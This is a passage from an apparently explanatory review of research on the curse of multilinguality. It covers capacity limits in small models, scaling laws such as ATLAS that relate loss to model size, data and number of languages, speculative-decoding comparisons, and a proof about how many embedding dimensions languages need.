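With 10 million tokens in the target language, a billion added tokens made the two smaller sizes worse, but not the largest.

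When a language already had a billion tokens of its own, adding text from other languages made models of every size worse at it. Adding a billion tokens from similar languages hurt the smallest models as much as removing 88 percent of the target-language text, and the largest as much as removing 63 percent. Similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones, which surprised Chang and colleagues.

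### How strong the evidence for a capacity limit is

Chang and colleagues think limited capacity probably causes the losses, because larger models gained more and lost less, and because losses grew as more text was added. Their design rules out reduced training in the target language as a cause, since they added other languages without removing any target-language text.

The difference between 88 and 63 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because converting a drop in score into an equivalent loss of text depends on how much each model benefits from more text. For example, if ten times as much text raises a small model's score by 0.2 and a larger model's by 0.6, then a drop of 0.2 is equivalent to losing 90 percent of the text for the small model but 54 percent for the larger one. Chang and colleagues found that more text helps mainly the larger models, so part of the difference may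 come from the conversion.

The low-resource gains don't have this problem. A model that benefits little from more text would appear to gain more, but the smallest models gained less.

Even if capacity is the cause, the limit depends on how efficiently a model uses its parameters. Howe and Wingate's models ran short of capacity storing multiple copies of English when they could have stored one, so a loss at 45 million parameters doesn't show how much capacity the languages need.

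### The case for working small

Training all 10,443 models took 1.87 × 10²⁰ operations. Training a single model with 8 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 41 times as many. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models are less likely to reach the capacity limits they describe, but argue that training them may not be worth the resources if results from small models can reasonably be extrapolated.

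That condition conflicts with their own explanation. If a shortage of capacity causes the losses, a larger model trained on the same text should lose less, and the percentages measured at 45 million parameters should not apply to it. If the 12 and 37 percent of text value that remained in the smallest and largest models lie on a straight line on logarithmic scales, the loss would disappear at about 200 million parameters. Two points cannot show that the trend is straight, and larger models usually train on far more text, which would use up some of the extra capacity. But the data are compatible with no loss in a model that is still small.

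Several of the conclusions don't require extrapolating to larger models. Adding text in other languages can harm a language even when none of its own training text is removed. A small amount of text in one language can become more useful when combined with text in languages with similar grammar. The results also apply directly to people who will use models of this size, such as communities with few computers. Chang and colleagues note that small models can do about as well as larger ones when text is scarce.

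Their broader claims do depend on it. They suggest that training on very many languages "may not be optimal for any languages involved" and that separate models for each language would probably be far more efficient. They also argue that a model with room for dozens of high-resource languages would be impractically large, citing evidence that English alone requires 70 billion parameters. That figure comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' work on Chinchilla, where it was the best size for a particular computing budget, not the minimum needed for English. Multiplying it by the number of languages would also assume that the languages share nothing.

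### A test at 1 and 3 billion parameters

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, tested these claims in models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. They trained the larger model on 100 billion tokens each time, 40 billion of them English, and divided the rest among a growing number of languages. They ran one series with each language at its natural share of the remaining text and another with a larger share for rare languages. The table gives the loss on English.

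| Languages | Natural shares | Larger shares for rare languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

Foroutan and colleagues' conclusion that more languages do not hurt English holds when each language keeps its natural share of the training data. When rare languages had larger shares, English loss rose each time languages were added, by 0.032 nats in total. This increase is small, and performance on English tasks changed by less than the margin of error. The series starts at 25 languages, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding the first 24.

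Another of their experiments, closer to Chang and colleagues' design, kept 90 billion tokens of non-English text and added up to 135 billion tokens of English. The loss on the other languages hardly changed in the 1.1-billion-parameter model, which was trained on about 205 tokens per parameter. Chang and colleagues' largest models had trained on only about 67 tokens per parameter when a billion added tokens set them back 63 percent. If tokens per parameter are a good guide to how short of capacity a model is, the 1.1-billion-parameter model should have been at least as short of it as Chang and colleagues' models.

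This is good evidence against applying the 63 percent to larger models. It doesn't show that adding languages does no harm, because Foroutan and colleagues report loss without converting it into an equivalent amount of training text, and late in training even a very small rise in loss may correspond to a lot of text. They also average over many languages, so improvements in some could hide declines in others.

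*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), which studies the correction of nonstandard spelling, extrapolates more cautiously. Most of the languages it covers did best in a model trained on only one to four languages. The paper predicts that larger models would tolerate more languages, but it notes that this is untested and presents its result as one about compact models. Predicting how added languages affect performance at other model sizes requires a formula that includes model size, data and the number of languages. Other researchers have since fitted one with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

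### Where small and large models disagree

Speculative decoding, a method for speeding up text generation, also provides a convenient way to compare a small and a large model's predictions directly. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and a large model checks them in a single pass. The program keeps or rejects each proposed token based on the probabilities from both models. It replaces the first rejected token in a way that keeps the probability of any given text the same as if the large model were generating alone.

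The expected share of proposals that the program keeps, the acceptance rate, depends only on how closely the two models agree. If p(x) is the large model's probability for token x and q(x) is the small model's, the rate at one position is:

acceptance rate = 1 − ½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Suppose the large model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the small model gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The differences add up to 0.4. Half of that is 0.2, so the acceptance rate is 80 percent.

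Paudel, Ginn and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality*, predicted lower rates for languages with little text. They think a small model learns a language like Spanish less precisely than a large model does, but still similarly. In a low-resource language, they think the small model also misses much of what the large model gains from other languages. Chang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since larger models gained more from added languages when the target language had little text.

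To test the prediction, Paudel and colleagues compared Qwen 3.5 models with 9 billion and 0.8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion and 1 billion. In the first version of the study, the models translated English sentences into eleven low-resource languages and wrote short stories in each. A later version drops Berber and Cherokee and adds German, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. Because the developers of Qwen and Llama do not publish their training data, the researchers used each language's size in FineWeb2, a public collection of web text, as a rough measure of how much text it has.

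In the eleven-language version, small and large models disagreed more on existing text in languages with less data, but the correlation was weak. The acceptance rate for translations correlated weakly and positively with the amount of data in both model families. For stories, the correlation was strong in Qwen and absent in Llama. Paudel and colleagues consider their prediction confirmed, though they note that complex word forms and closeness to other languages could also affect the results.

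Translation quality shows the differences between languages more clearly. The later version reports chrF, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The last column gives the small model's score as a percentage of the large model's.

| Language | Qwen, 9 billion | Qwen, 0.8 billion | Small as share of large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
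| Spanish | 58.7 | 44.4 | 76% |
| German | 49.9 | 37.8 | 76% |
| Guarani | 12.6 | 9.4 | 75% |
| Tamazight | 1.5 | 1.0 | 67% |
| Chinese | 31.4 | 19.9 | 63% |
| Quechua | 22.0 | 13.1 | 60% |
| Hindi | 28.7 | 16.8 | 59% |
| Igbo | 21.1 | 10.5 | 50% |
| Yoruba | 18.3 | 8.7 | 48% |
| Occitan | 37.3 | 17.7 | 47% |
| Hawaiian | 28.9 | 9.8 | 34% |
| Nepali | 41.3 | 5.0 | 12% |
| Amharic | 13.3 | 0.9 | 7% |

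The gap seems to be widest in languages that the large model has learned reasonably well and the small one has not. The languages with the least text do not have the widest gap. Nepali has 27 gigabytes in FineWeb2, more than any of the other low-resource languages, but the small model could barely translate into it. In Guarani and Tamazight, the two models' scores are close because both did badly.

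An earlier study, *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025), also suggests that the amount of text is only part of the explanation. The speed-up on mathematics problems was 60 percent lower in Telugu than in English, but the slowest language was Japanese, which has plenty of text. Acceptance rates were higher in languages where the models gave more accurate answers.

Neither study isolates the curse of multilinguality. A 0.8-billion-parameter model trained only on Nepali might also disagree with a 9-billion-parameter one, so testing for the curse would require small models trained on different numbers of languages. The disagreement still matters when using a small model to learn about a large one. The small Qwen model is a fairly good substitute for the large one in Spanish or German, at least in its predictions, but a poor one in Nepali or Amharic, and an average over all thirteen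 languages would hide this difference.

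## A scaling law for the number of languages, from 10 million to 8 billion parameters

Chang and colleagues measured large losses from added languages at 45 million parameters, while Foroutan and colleagues measured almost none at 3 billion. Testing whether model size explains the difference requires a formula that relates loss to model size, the amount of training text and the number of languages. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) fitted one in *ATLAS*, as part of a project with 774 training runs. According to their formula, the loss from extra languages shrinks toward zero as a model grows, but a developer who wants to cancel that loss must enlarge the model by the same factor whatever its starting size.

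### The models behind the formula

The paper gives two upper limits for model size, 2 billion parameters in its introduction and 8 billion in its abstract and conclusion. For the runs that varied the number of languages, the appendix lists 11 sizes: 9, 67, 146, 238, 368, 662 and 852 million parameters, then 1.3, 2.0, 4.3 and 8.5 billion. So the higher limit is the right one for these runs. (The appendix also counts 120 runs for 12 mixtures of languages, which makes ten sizes, so one may have dropped out.)

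These totals include the embedding table, which holds 8.3 million of the smallest model's 9 million parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the total number of parameters grows 935-fold, but the number in the layers grows more than 10,000-fold.

The mixtures had 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 24, 32 or 50 languages, including four sets of 4 languages and two sets of 8. All the text came from MADLAD-400, a collection of web pages in more than 400 languages, and each language in a mixture supplied an equal share. Longpre and colleagues also fitted the law to runs with one or two languages. They used a version of the loss that doesn't depend on the vocabulary, which makes languages easier to compare.

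### The three terms

The formula for the loss on one language is:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens in each language. The other symbols are fitted values.

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict the next word with certainty. The second term, the capacity term, is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third, the data term, is the extra loss from limited text. With one language, K^φ and K^ψ both equal 1, which leaves the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

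The exponents φ and ψ describe how the capacity and data terms change with the number of languages. Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. With 50 languages, the capacity term is therefore 50^0.11 = 1.54 times as large as with one, and the data term is 50^−0.04 = 0.86 times as large. Adding languages leaves less capacity for each, but text in one language can partly substitute for text in another.

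### Making room for four times as many languages

Suppose a developer wants to retrain a model on four times as many languages without raising the loss on any of the old ones. One way is to bring each term back to its old value. For the capacity term, this means:

A·(4K)^φ / N′^α = A·K^φ / N^α, so N′/N = 4^(φ/α)

The same step for the data term gives D′/D = 4^(ψ/β). If the original model had the best balance of parameters and text for its compute budget, this is also the solution that needs the least compute.

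Longpre and colleagues calculate that the new model needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. That text is split among four times as many languages, so each gets 2.74/4 = 0.68 times as much as before, or 32 percent less. They don't report α and β, but the two multiples imply that φ/α is about 0.24 and ψ/β about −0.27, which makes α about 0.45 and β about 0.15. The table applies these ratios to the paper's example and to a move from one language to 50.

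| | Four times the languages | From 1 language to 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | × 1.4 | × 2.6 |
| Tokens per language | × 0.68 | × 0.34 |
| Total tokens | × 2.74 | × 17 |
| Computation | × 3.84 | × 44 |

Training the joint model takes only about 11 percent less computation than training 50 separate single-language models. The reduction in size is much larger. The joint model has 2.6 times as many parameters as one single-language model, compared with 50 times as many for the separate models combined.

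The extra computation needed also depends very little on how the developer divides it between a larger model and more text. With the same exponents, a developer could keep the model the same size and quadruple the number of languages by giving each language about as much text as before. Computation would rise about fourfold instead of 3.84-fold. The competition for parameters and the benefit from shared text nearly cancel out here, which is why Longpre and colleagues call the curse of multilinguality mild.

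### A shrinking penalty and a constant multiple

The part of the loss that extra languages add to the capacity term is:

penalty = A·(K^φ − 1) / N^α

N appears only in the denominator, so the penalty approaches zero as the model grows. To see how quickly, suppose that the capacity term for one language is 1 nat at 10 million parameters. (Longpre and colleagues don't print A, so this starting value is invented.)

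| Parameters | Capacity term, 1 language | Capacity term, 50 languages | Penalty | Parameters that would cancel it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 1.000 | 1.538 | 0.538 | 26 million |
| 100 million | 0.352 | 0.542 | 0.190 | 260 million |
| 1 billion | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.067 | 2.6 billion |
| 8 billion | 0.048 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 21 billion |

Over this range the loss penalty falls by a factor of about 20, but the model always has to be K^(φ/α) = 50^0.24, or about 2.6, times as large to cancel it. A model with 10 million parameters needs 16 million more, and one with 8 billion needs almost 13 billion more. Whether the curse fades with scale therefore depends on whether it is measured by the loss or by the proportional increase in parameters needed to cancel it.

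A multiple of 2.6 is small, though. If each of 50 languages had its own fiftieth of the parameters, the capacity term would be A·50^α / N^α. φ would then equal α, about 0.45, and cancelling the penalty would take 50 times the parameters. Chang and colleagues come close to assuming this when they suggest that a model with room for dozens of languages would be impractically large. The fitted φ of 0.11 is good evidence against that assumption.

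XLM-R's development offers a rough independent check of the formula. Under the formula, going from 7 to 30 languages requires 1.42 times the parameters, and Conneau and colleagues made up for the added languages with a model about 1.39 times as large. Going from 7 to 100 requires 1.91 times the parameters, and a model about 1.82 times as large was not enough. They measured accuracy on XNLI and didn't give languages equal shares, so the close agreement is partly luck, but the formula is at least in the right range for a very different kind of model.

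The penalty disappears completely as models grow only if each language keeps the same amount of text. When the total is fixed, each of 50 languages gets a fiftieth of the text, and the data term becomes B·K^(ψ+β) divided by the total tokens raised to β. This term is about 1.5 times as large with 50 languages as with one, and adding parameters doesn't reduce it. At a fixed total of 25 billion tokens, Longpre and colleagues still found that the measured penalty declined as a percentage of the loss as models grew. The number of languages mattered more than either model size or total text.

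### Two earlier measurements of the tax

Researchers had already found a constant tax in machine translation. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) trained more than 200 translation models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters outside the embeddings. Most of these models learned two tasks, such as English to German and English to Chinese, in varying proportions. They had at least 600 million sentences per task and trained the models almost until the loss stopped falling, so model capacity was the main limit.

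They then calculated how large a model trained on only one task would have to be to reach the same loss. They call this the effective number of parameters. As a fraction of the whole model, it was the same at every size:

effective fraction = (β₁/β_p)^(1/α)

Here β_p is the fitted multiplier on the capacity term when a task makes up a fraction p of the training examples, and β₁ is its value when the model learns only that task. N doesn't appear because changing the proportions changed the multiplier but not the exponent.

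For translation out of English, the effective fraction was close to p. A model that split its training evenly between German and Chinese did about as well on German as a German-only model half its size, so the two tasks shared almost nothing. Replacing Chinese with French, which is closer to German, made no significant difference. The tasks shared much more when the translation was into English.

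By ATLAS's formula, a model needs 2^0.24 = 1.18 times the parameters to add a second language, whereas Fernandes and colleagues found that it needs about twice the parameters to add a second translation task out of English. Both studies found a constant multiple, but its size depends on the task, and perhaps on how close a model is to its capacity limit, so a multiple measured in one setting is a poor guide to another.

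He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, proposed a different formula. They trained more than 100 models on 23 languages from five families, with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters outside the embeddings. For each family:

L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) · p^−γ

D is now the total number of tokens and p is the family's share of them. Since γ doesn't change with N or D, a smaller share raises the loss by the same percentage in every model. For a total of 50 billion tokens, the table shows how much higher each family's loss was when it had a fifth of the text than when it had all of it.

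| Family | 85 million parameters | 1.2 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Romance | 14.5% | 14.2% |
| Slavic | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Indic | 26.1% | 27.3% |
| Germanic | 14.2% | 13.4% |
| Sino-Tibetan (Chinese) | 18.3% | 21.6% |

The percentages barely change over a 14-fold range of model sizes. The penalty for the Romance languages does fall when measured in nats, from about 0.35 to 0.29, but only because the larger model's loss is lower overall. These figures are consistent with the shrinking penalty in ATLAS, because each family here also lost four-fifths of its text, and a larger model doesn't replace the missing text.

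The formula can't hold indefinitely. With unlimited parameters and text, the predicted loss is E·p^−γ, so a family with a small share of the text would always do worse than one with a large share. But the share should stop mattering at that point, because a fifth of unlimited text is still unlimited.

He and colleagues also assume that languages help each other only within a family. To test this, they fixed the share of Romance text and varied the Germanic and Slavic shares, and the Romance loss barely changed. When they split the Indic languages into two groups, more text in one group did help the other.

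*ShapleyLaw* (2026) criticizes the assumption with the example of a model trained on Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Because the three languages belong to different families, the formula predicts the same loss on Chinese whether the rest of the text is mostly Japanese or mostly Spanish. Foroutan and colleagues found transfer across families in models with 1.1 billion parameters. When they mixed Slavic languages with a dominant language, English helped about as much as Russian until the dominant language made up half the text. Beyond that, Russian was slightly better, and the two together worked best.

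### Predicting the largest models

Longpre and colleagues tested how well several formulas predict larger models. They set aside the runs with 660 million and 8 billion parameters, fitted each formula to the others, and compared its predictions with the measured losses. Their score is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for guessing the average of the held-out losses every time, and negative for anything worse. Suppose three held-out models have losses of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and a formula predicts 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The squared errors add up to 0.03 and the squared differences from the average to 0.02, so R² is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, even though the formula put the models in the right order and was off by 0.1 each time. A modest but consistent error can therefore make R² negative when the held-out losses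 are close together.

| Formula | Runs with one language | Runs with several languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla | 0.68 | −0.99 |
| He and colleagues | not applicable | −0.65 |
| ATLAS, counting only text in the tested language | 0.88 | −0.75 |
| ATLAS, counting other languages too | not applicable | 0.89 |

A score of −0.99 means that the squared errors were about twice those from guessing the same value every time. The Chinchilla formula did reasonably well on single-language runs, so the larger models themselves were not hard to predict. The errors came from the text in other languages, which the formula ignores when D counts only the tested language.

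ATLAS replaces D with an effective amount of text:

D_eff = D_target + τ₁D₁ + τ₂D₂ + τ₃D₃ + τ_other·D_other

Each τ is a fitted weight. If Spanish has a weight of 0.2 for French, 10 billion Spanish tokens count as 2 billion French ones. Three languages that often appear alongside the tested one get their own weights, and the rest share a single weight. The formula also gives repeated text less value with each pass.

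Two models might each train on 10 billion tokens of French, while one also trains on 10 billion tokens of Spanish and the other on 190 billion tokens in 19 other languages. A formula that counts only French treats their training data as identical. This is a serious problem if the amount of other text grows with model size. Longpre and colleagues used batches eight times as large for their biggest models as for their smallest, so the biggest models trained on eight times as much text over the same number of steps. Fitting a formula without the other languages may attribute the effect of that text to the extra parameters, which would make predictions for the next larger size wrong. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but adding a single weight for all other languages raised the score from −0.75 to 0.89.

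The three individual weights made no difference to predictions for larger models, but they raised R² from 0.66 to 0.82 for new mixtures of languages. Predictions for a larger model apparently require knowing how much other text there is, and predictions for a new mixture also require knowing which languages that text is in.

The score of 0.89 is weaker evidence about extrapolation than it looks. The 660-million-parameter models lie inside the range used for the fit, and the 8-billion-parameter models are only about twice as large as the next size down. Nobody tried to predict their results from runs at 10 or 100 million parameters. The test also used the formula with effective text, which doesn't contain K. For the formula with K, Longpre and colleagues report an R² of at least 0.87, but this measures fit, and they give no separate score for held-out sizes. The multiple of 2.6 therefore describes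 the models they trained and hasn't been tested as a forecast.

A formula can also help in choosing how to divide training data among language families even if it mispredicts a large model's loss. He et al. used their 85-million-parameter models to find the shares that minimize the combined loss over all five families, with each family's loss measured relative to training on that family alone. At 1.2 billion parameters, these shares gave a total of 5.904, compared with 5.946 for equal shares and 5.982 for shares proportional to the available text. The improvement over equal shares is under 1 percent, but the shares found with the small models gave the lowest total of the options tested.

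### Larger models in other experiments

Longpre and colleagues' bilingual runs give more direct evidence about size. For each pair of languages, they compared the tokens that a bilingual model and a single-language model needed to reach the same loss:

transfer score = 2 − (tokens for the bilingual model) / (tokens for the single-language model)

The fraction is the slowdown that Howe and Wingate measured for cloned languages. When a model has enough capacity, the fraction is 0 if it learns the two languages separately and 1 if it treats them as a single language.

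As models grew, scores rose modestly for pairs of languages that helped each other, such as Spanish and Portuguese, and moved closer to 0 for pairs that hurt each other, such as English and Chinese. But at 2 billion parameters the average score was still negative, at −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Longpre and colleagues measured fewer than 100 pairs directly and used a statistical model to estimate most of the scores from other runs.

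Foroutan and colleagues agree that capacity is finite but attach more importance to the training text. In their 3-billion-parameter models, going from 25 to 400 languages left the loss on the other non-English languages stable when each language had its natural share of the text. When rare languages had larger shares, the loss rose by up to about 0.1 nats. Part of that rise came from taking text away from the languages already present, since the rise was smaller when those languages' text was kept fixed.

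They call the remaining problem a "curse of data quality", because the rarest languages tend to have the noisiest text. That is plausible, but they didn't vary text quality while keeping the languages the same. Larger shares for rare languages also leave less room for German and French, which they say help English.

Their results are compatible with ATLAS, because K means something different in the two studies. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, so doubling K halved each language's share of the mixture. With natural shares, the last 200 of 400 languages supply very little text, and the model needs few parameters for them. Putting K = 400 into the formula for such a model would greatly overstate the penalty.

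*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (Kesen, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) studies models that have no vocabulary. These models read text as an image cut into small patches and learn to fill in missing patches. They therefore avoid the vocabulary limit that complicated the XLM-R experiments, but their layers can still have too few parameters.

Kesen and colleagues trained 86-million-parameter models on 4, 8 and 16 languages, with the same amount of text and number of passes per language. They compared the models on the four languages they shared: English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian. Going from 4 languages to 16 lowered results on all five sets of tasks. Adding four languages in the familiar Latin script lowered results about as much as adding four in new scripts.

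A 307-million-parameter model trained on all 16 languages recovered these losses and beat the small four-language model on every set. On the English tasks, it scored 79.6, compared with 73.3 for the small 16-language model.

The result fits the ATLAS formula, under which a model needs only 1.4 times the parameters when the number of languages quadruples. The larger pixel model had 3.6 times as many. But the result fits equally well whether the penalty for adding languages shrinks as models grow or stays constant. Kesen and colleagues didn't train a 307-million-parameter model on only four languages, so they can't tell whether adding the other 12 reduced the larger model's performance by less or the model just performed better to begin with. They used two sizes and trained each model once, and they warn that small differences may be due to chance.

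They also tested whether a sentence's representation inside the models was closer to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated sentence in the translation's language. In the last layer of the small models, this happened less often as the number of languages rose. Adding parameters restored performance, but it did not restore alignment in every layer. The larger model scored higher than the small one in the middle layers, but its score fell toward the end, and in the last layer the small model matched or overtook it.

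### Equal shares, repeated text and loss

The sets of up to 32 languages contain mostly languages with plenty of text, whereas the 50-language mixture adds languages with little, such as Bambara, Ewe and Samoan. Because each language gets an equal share of the training tokens, a model has to repeat the text of these languages many times. Even Swahili has only 770 million tokens in MADLAD-400. In a run of 30,000 steps, the largest models train on about 126 billion tokens, or 2.5 billion per language, which means more than three passes through the Swahili text. The formula with K counts repeated text the same as new text, so some of the penalty it assigns to the number of languages may come from repetition.

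The exponents are also too uncertain to justify two decimal places. In the paper's separate fits for models trained on one language, the exponent on N ranges from 0.26 for Swahili to 0.64 for French. For English it is 0.41 with an English vocabulary and 0.63 with a multilingual one. Longpre and colleagues got similar values of φ and ψ for each of eight languages, which is reassuring, but they give no margins of error. The multiple for 50 languages depends on φ divided by α, so a modest error in either would change it noticeably.

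Developers of commercial models rarely use equal shares, and many train well past the point where it would have been better to use the computation on a larger model. Their models are also much larger. Mistral Large 4 has over 120 times as many total parameters as the biggest model behind the formula, and it uses only a fraction of them for each token, which N doesn't reflect.

Loss is also weak evidence of how a model arranges its languages. If fifty languages each perform as if they had 39 percent of the model, they must be using many of the same parameters. They could be sharing grammar and facts, or mainly general-purpose machinery such as the induction circuit, and φ would be well below α in either case.

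## How many dimensions a shared embedding space needs

Longpre and colleagues' formula describes trained models with up to about 8 billion parameters, whereas a mathematical proof can apply to models of any size. In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) proved that the length of a model's lists of values needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to hold them without loss of quality, and that 30 extra values are enough for all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. But when they trained small models on up to 100 languages, quality fell in half of the settings they tried.

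### Two conditions for a perfect space

An embedding is a vector, and the proof treats its dimension, the number of values it contains, as the model's capacity. Bafna and colleagues start from a reference space that represents concepts well, such as the English part of a good model, where concept c has the embedding z(c). In the multilingual space, the same concept in language ℓ has the embedding x(c, ℓ).

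Their first condition is that every language ranks similarities in the same order as the reference space. For any concepts c, c′, d and d′:

cos(z(c), z(c′)) ≤ cos(z(d), z(d′)) exactly when cos(x(c, ℓ), x(c′, ℓ)) ≤ cos(x(d, ℓ), x(d′, ℓ))

If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark", then "Hund" must be closer to "Katze" than to "bellen". The second condition is alignment. For any two different concepts c and c′ and any languages ℓ, m and n:

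cos(x(c, ℓ), x(c, m)) > cos(x(c, ℓ), x(c′, n))

So "dog" must be closer to "Hund" than to "cat", "Katze" or any other word with a different meaning.

A model could meet both conditions simply by giving "dog" and "Hund" the same embedding, but then it could not distinguish the languages. Bafna and colleagues therefore also require the similarity between any two embeddings to stay below a fixed limit, which is less than 1 and does not depend on the number of languages.

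### The proof

The proof builds each embedding from two parts, one for the concept and one for the language. The language part, u(ℓ), is the same for every word in the language and occupies dimensions of its own. If both parts have length 1, the similarity between any two embeddings is the average of two similarities:

cos(x(c, ℓ), x(d, m)) = ½ [cos(z(c), z(d)) + cos(u(ℓ), u(m))]

Within one language, the second term is always 1, so each similarity becomes half its original value plus one half. This keeps the ranking unchanged, which meets the first condition.

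For alignment, let γ be an upper limit on the similarity between different concepts in the reference space. Two words with different meanings then have a similarity below ½(γ + 1), while a word and its translation have a similarity of ½(1 + cos(u(ℓ), u(m))). A word is therefore always closer to its translation than to a word with a different meaning if the similarity between the language parts is above γ. That similarity must also stay below some limit ρ < 1, or the languages would become indistinguishable.

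Suppose γ is 0.9, "dog" and "cat" have a similarity of 0.8 in the reference space, and the language parts for English and German have a similarity of 0.95. In the multilingual space, "dog" has a similarity of 0.975 to "Hund", 0.9 to "cat" and 0.875 to "Katze", as alignment requires. If the language parts were perpendicular, the similarity of "dog" to "Hund" would be only 0.5, and alignment would fail.

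The number of language parts that fit between the two limits grows exponentially with the dimensions available, so the dimensions needed grow with the logarithm of the number of languages.

Bafna and colleagues also prove that no arrangement can use fundamentally fewer dimensions. The versions of one concept in L languages must all differ by some minimum angle, so round patches on the sphere centered on each version, with a radius of half that angle, don't overlap. Each patch covers a share of the sphere that shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added, so the number of patches that fit grows at most exponentially with the number of dimensions. Any such space therefore needs at least a constant multiple of log L dimensions.

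### Why so many directions fit

At most k directions can be perpendicular to one another in k dimensions, but many more fit if small deviations are allowed. In four dimensions, for example, the four axes are perpendicular to one another, and so are the directions (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Each of these four is 60 degrees from every axis, so all eight directions are at least 60 degrees apart.

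With more dimensions, random choice is enough. Let each direction be a list of k values, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The cosine similarity of two such lists is the average of k products, which are also +1 or −1 with equal probability. Like the average of many coin tosses, it is usually close to zero. *Optimal universal sets for submodular functions* (2026) gives a standard bound on the exceptions:

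chance that a pair's similarity lies outside ±ε < 2e^(−ε²k/2)

Among n directions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the number of pairs times this chance is at most 1, some choice of directions has no exceptions at all. That holds once k reaches (2/ε²) × ln(n(n − 1)). With similarities of up to 0.3 either way, or at least 72 degrees between directions, this gives:

| Directions | Dimensions that are enough |
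| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 307 |
| 10,000 | 410 |
| 100,000 | 512 |

Each tenfold increase in directions adds only about 102 dimensions. Kainen and Kůrková discovered in 1993 that such exponentially large sets exist, according to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018). The bound can overestimate the number of dimensions needed. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) used a computer search to fit 100 directions into 32 dimensions with no similarity above 0.21, whereas the bound gives more than 400 dimensions.

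### From 10 languages to 7,000

The language parts in the proof can't be nearly perpendicular, because they need similarities above γ. For their example of 7,000 languages, Bafna and colleagues set the limits at 0.9 and 0.99. They give every language part a large component that all languages share and a small one of its own, so that:

cos(u(ℓ), u(m)) = 0.945 + 0.055 × (similarity of the languages' own components)

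This stays within the limits as long as the similarity between any two languages' own components is between −9/11 and 9/11, which means they are at least 35 degrees apart. The shared component takes one dimension and the languages' own components take 29. In 29 dimensions, a random pair falls outside that range with a probability of about 3.3 in 100 million. With 24.5 million pairs, the expected number of violations is 0.82. Since this is below 1, at least one arrangement must have no violations.

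The other rows below show the same calculation for fewer languages. The last two columns compare the extra dimensions with the 64 dimensions of Dufter and Schütze's small BERT and the 768 of standard BERT.

| Languages | Extra dimensions | As a share of 64 | As a share of 768 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 13% | 1% |
| 100 | 15 | 23% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 23 | 36% | 3% |
| 7,000 | 30 | 47% | 4% |

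These numbers are sufficient, but a more efficient arrangement might need fewer. They depend on very fine distinctions between a word and its translation, which may differ by as little as 0.005 in cosine similarity in the multilingual space, whereas different concepts in the reference space differ by at least 0.1. A model that needed wider gaps between languages would need more dimensions.

### The curse in trained models

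Bafna and colleagues then trained four-layer BERT-style models on nine sets of languages, the largest with 100, using five random seeds each. They added languages in order of how much text each had and kept the dimension fixed. They report the results as graphs and give no parameter count.

To test the first condition, they took each sentence's 20 nearest neighbours in a language and counted how many matched its neighbours in a strong English model. They also measured how well the models predicted hidden tokens. They tested alignment with a sentence-retrieval test like Dufter and Schütze's.

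They varied three choices: whether total training text stayed at 500 million tokens or grew with the number of languages, whether languages had equal or natural shares of the text, and whether the average covered all languages or only the original ten.

| Total text | Shares | Average over all languages | Average over the original ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | Equal | worse | worse |
| Fixed | Natural | worse | not consistently worse |
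| Growing | Equal | stable or better | stable or better |
| Growing | Natural | worse | roughly stable |

"Worse" means that all the measures declined. When a fixed total of text is split equally, going from 10 languages to 100 cuts each language's text from 50 million tokens to 5 million. When the total grew so that each language kept its 50 million, the measures did not decline. With natural shares, the average over all languages fell largely because the added languages had little text. So none of the four declines shows that adding languages does harm when every language keeps enough text.

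This is consistent with the large losses Chang and colleagues measured, which were in languages with at least twice as much text as any language had here.

The trained models also did not arrange languages as the proof does. In the one setting where the average over all languages held up, the differences between translations spread over as much as half of the available dimensions. Directions for language and meaning overlapped heavily, whereas the proof keeps them perpendicular. Larger models may come closer to the proof's arrangement. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, found that languages in XLM-R occupy similar subspaces once each language's average is subtracted. Shifting internal states by these averages made the model predict tokens in another language. But *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) found that token embeddings separate by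 writing system in a large version of XLM-R and mix much more in mT5-XL, another multilingual model. Training can therefore produce quite different arrangements.

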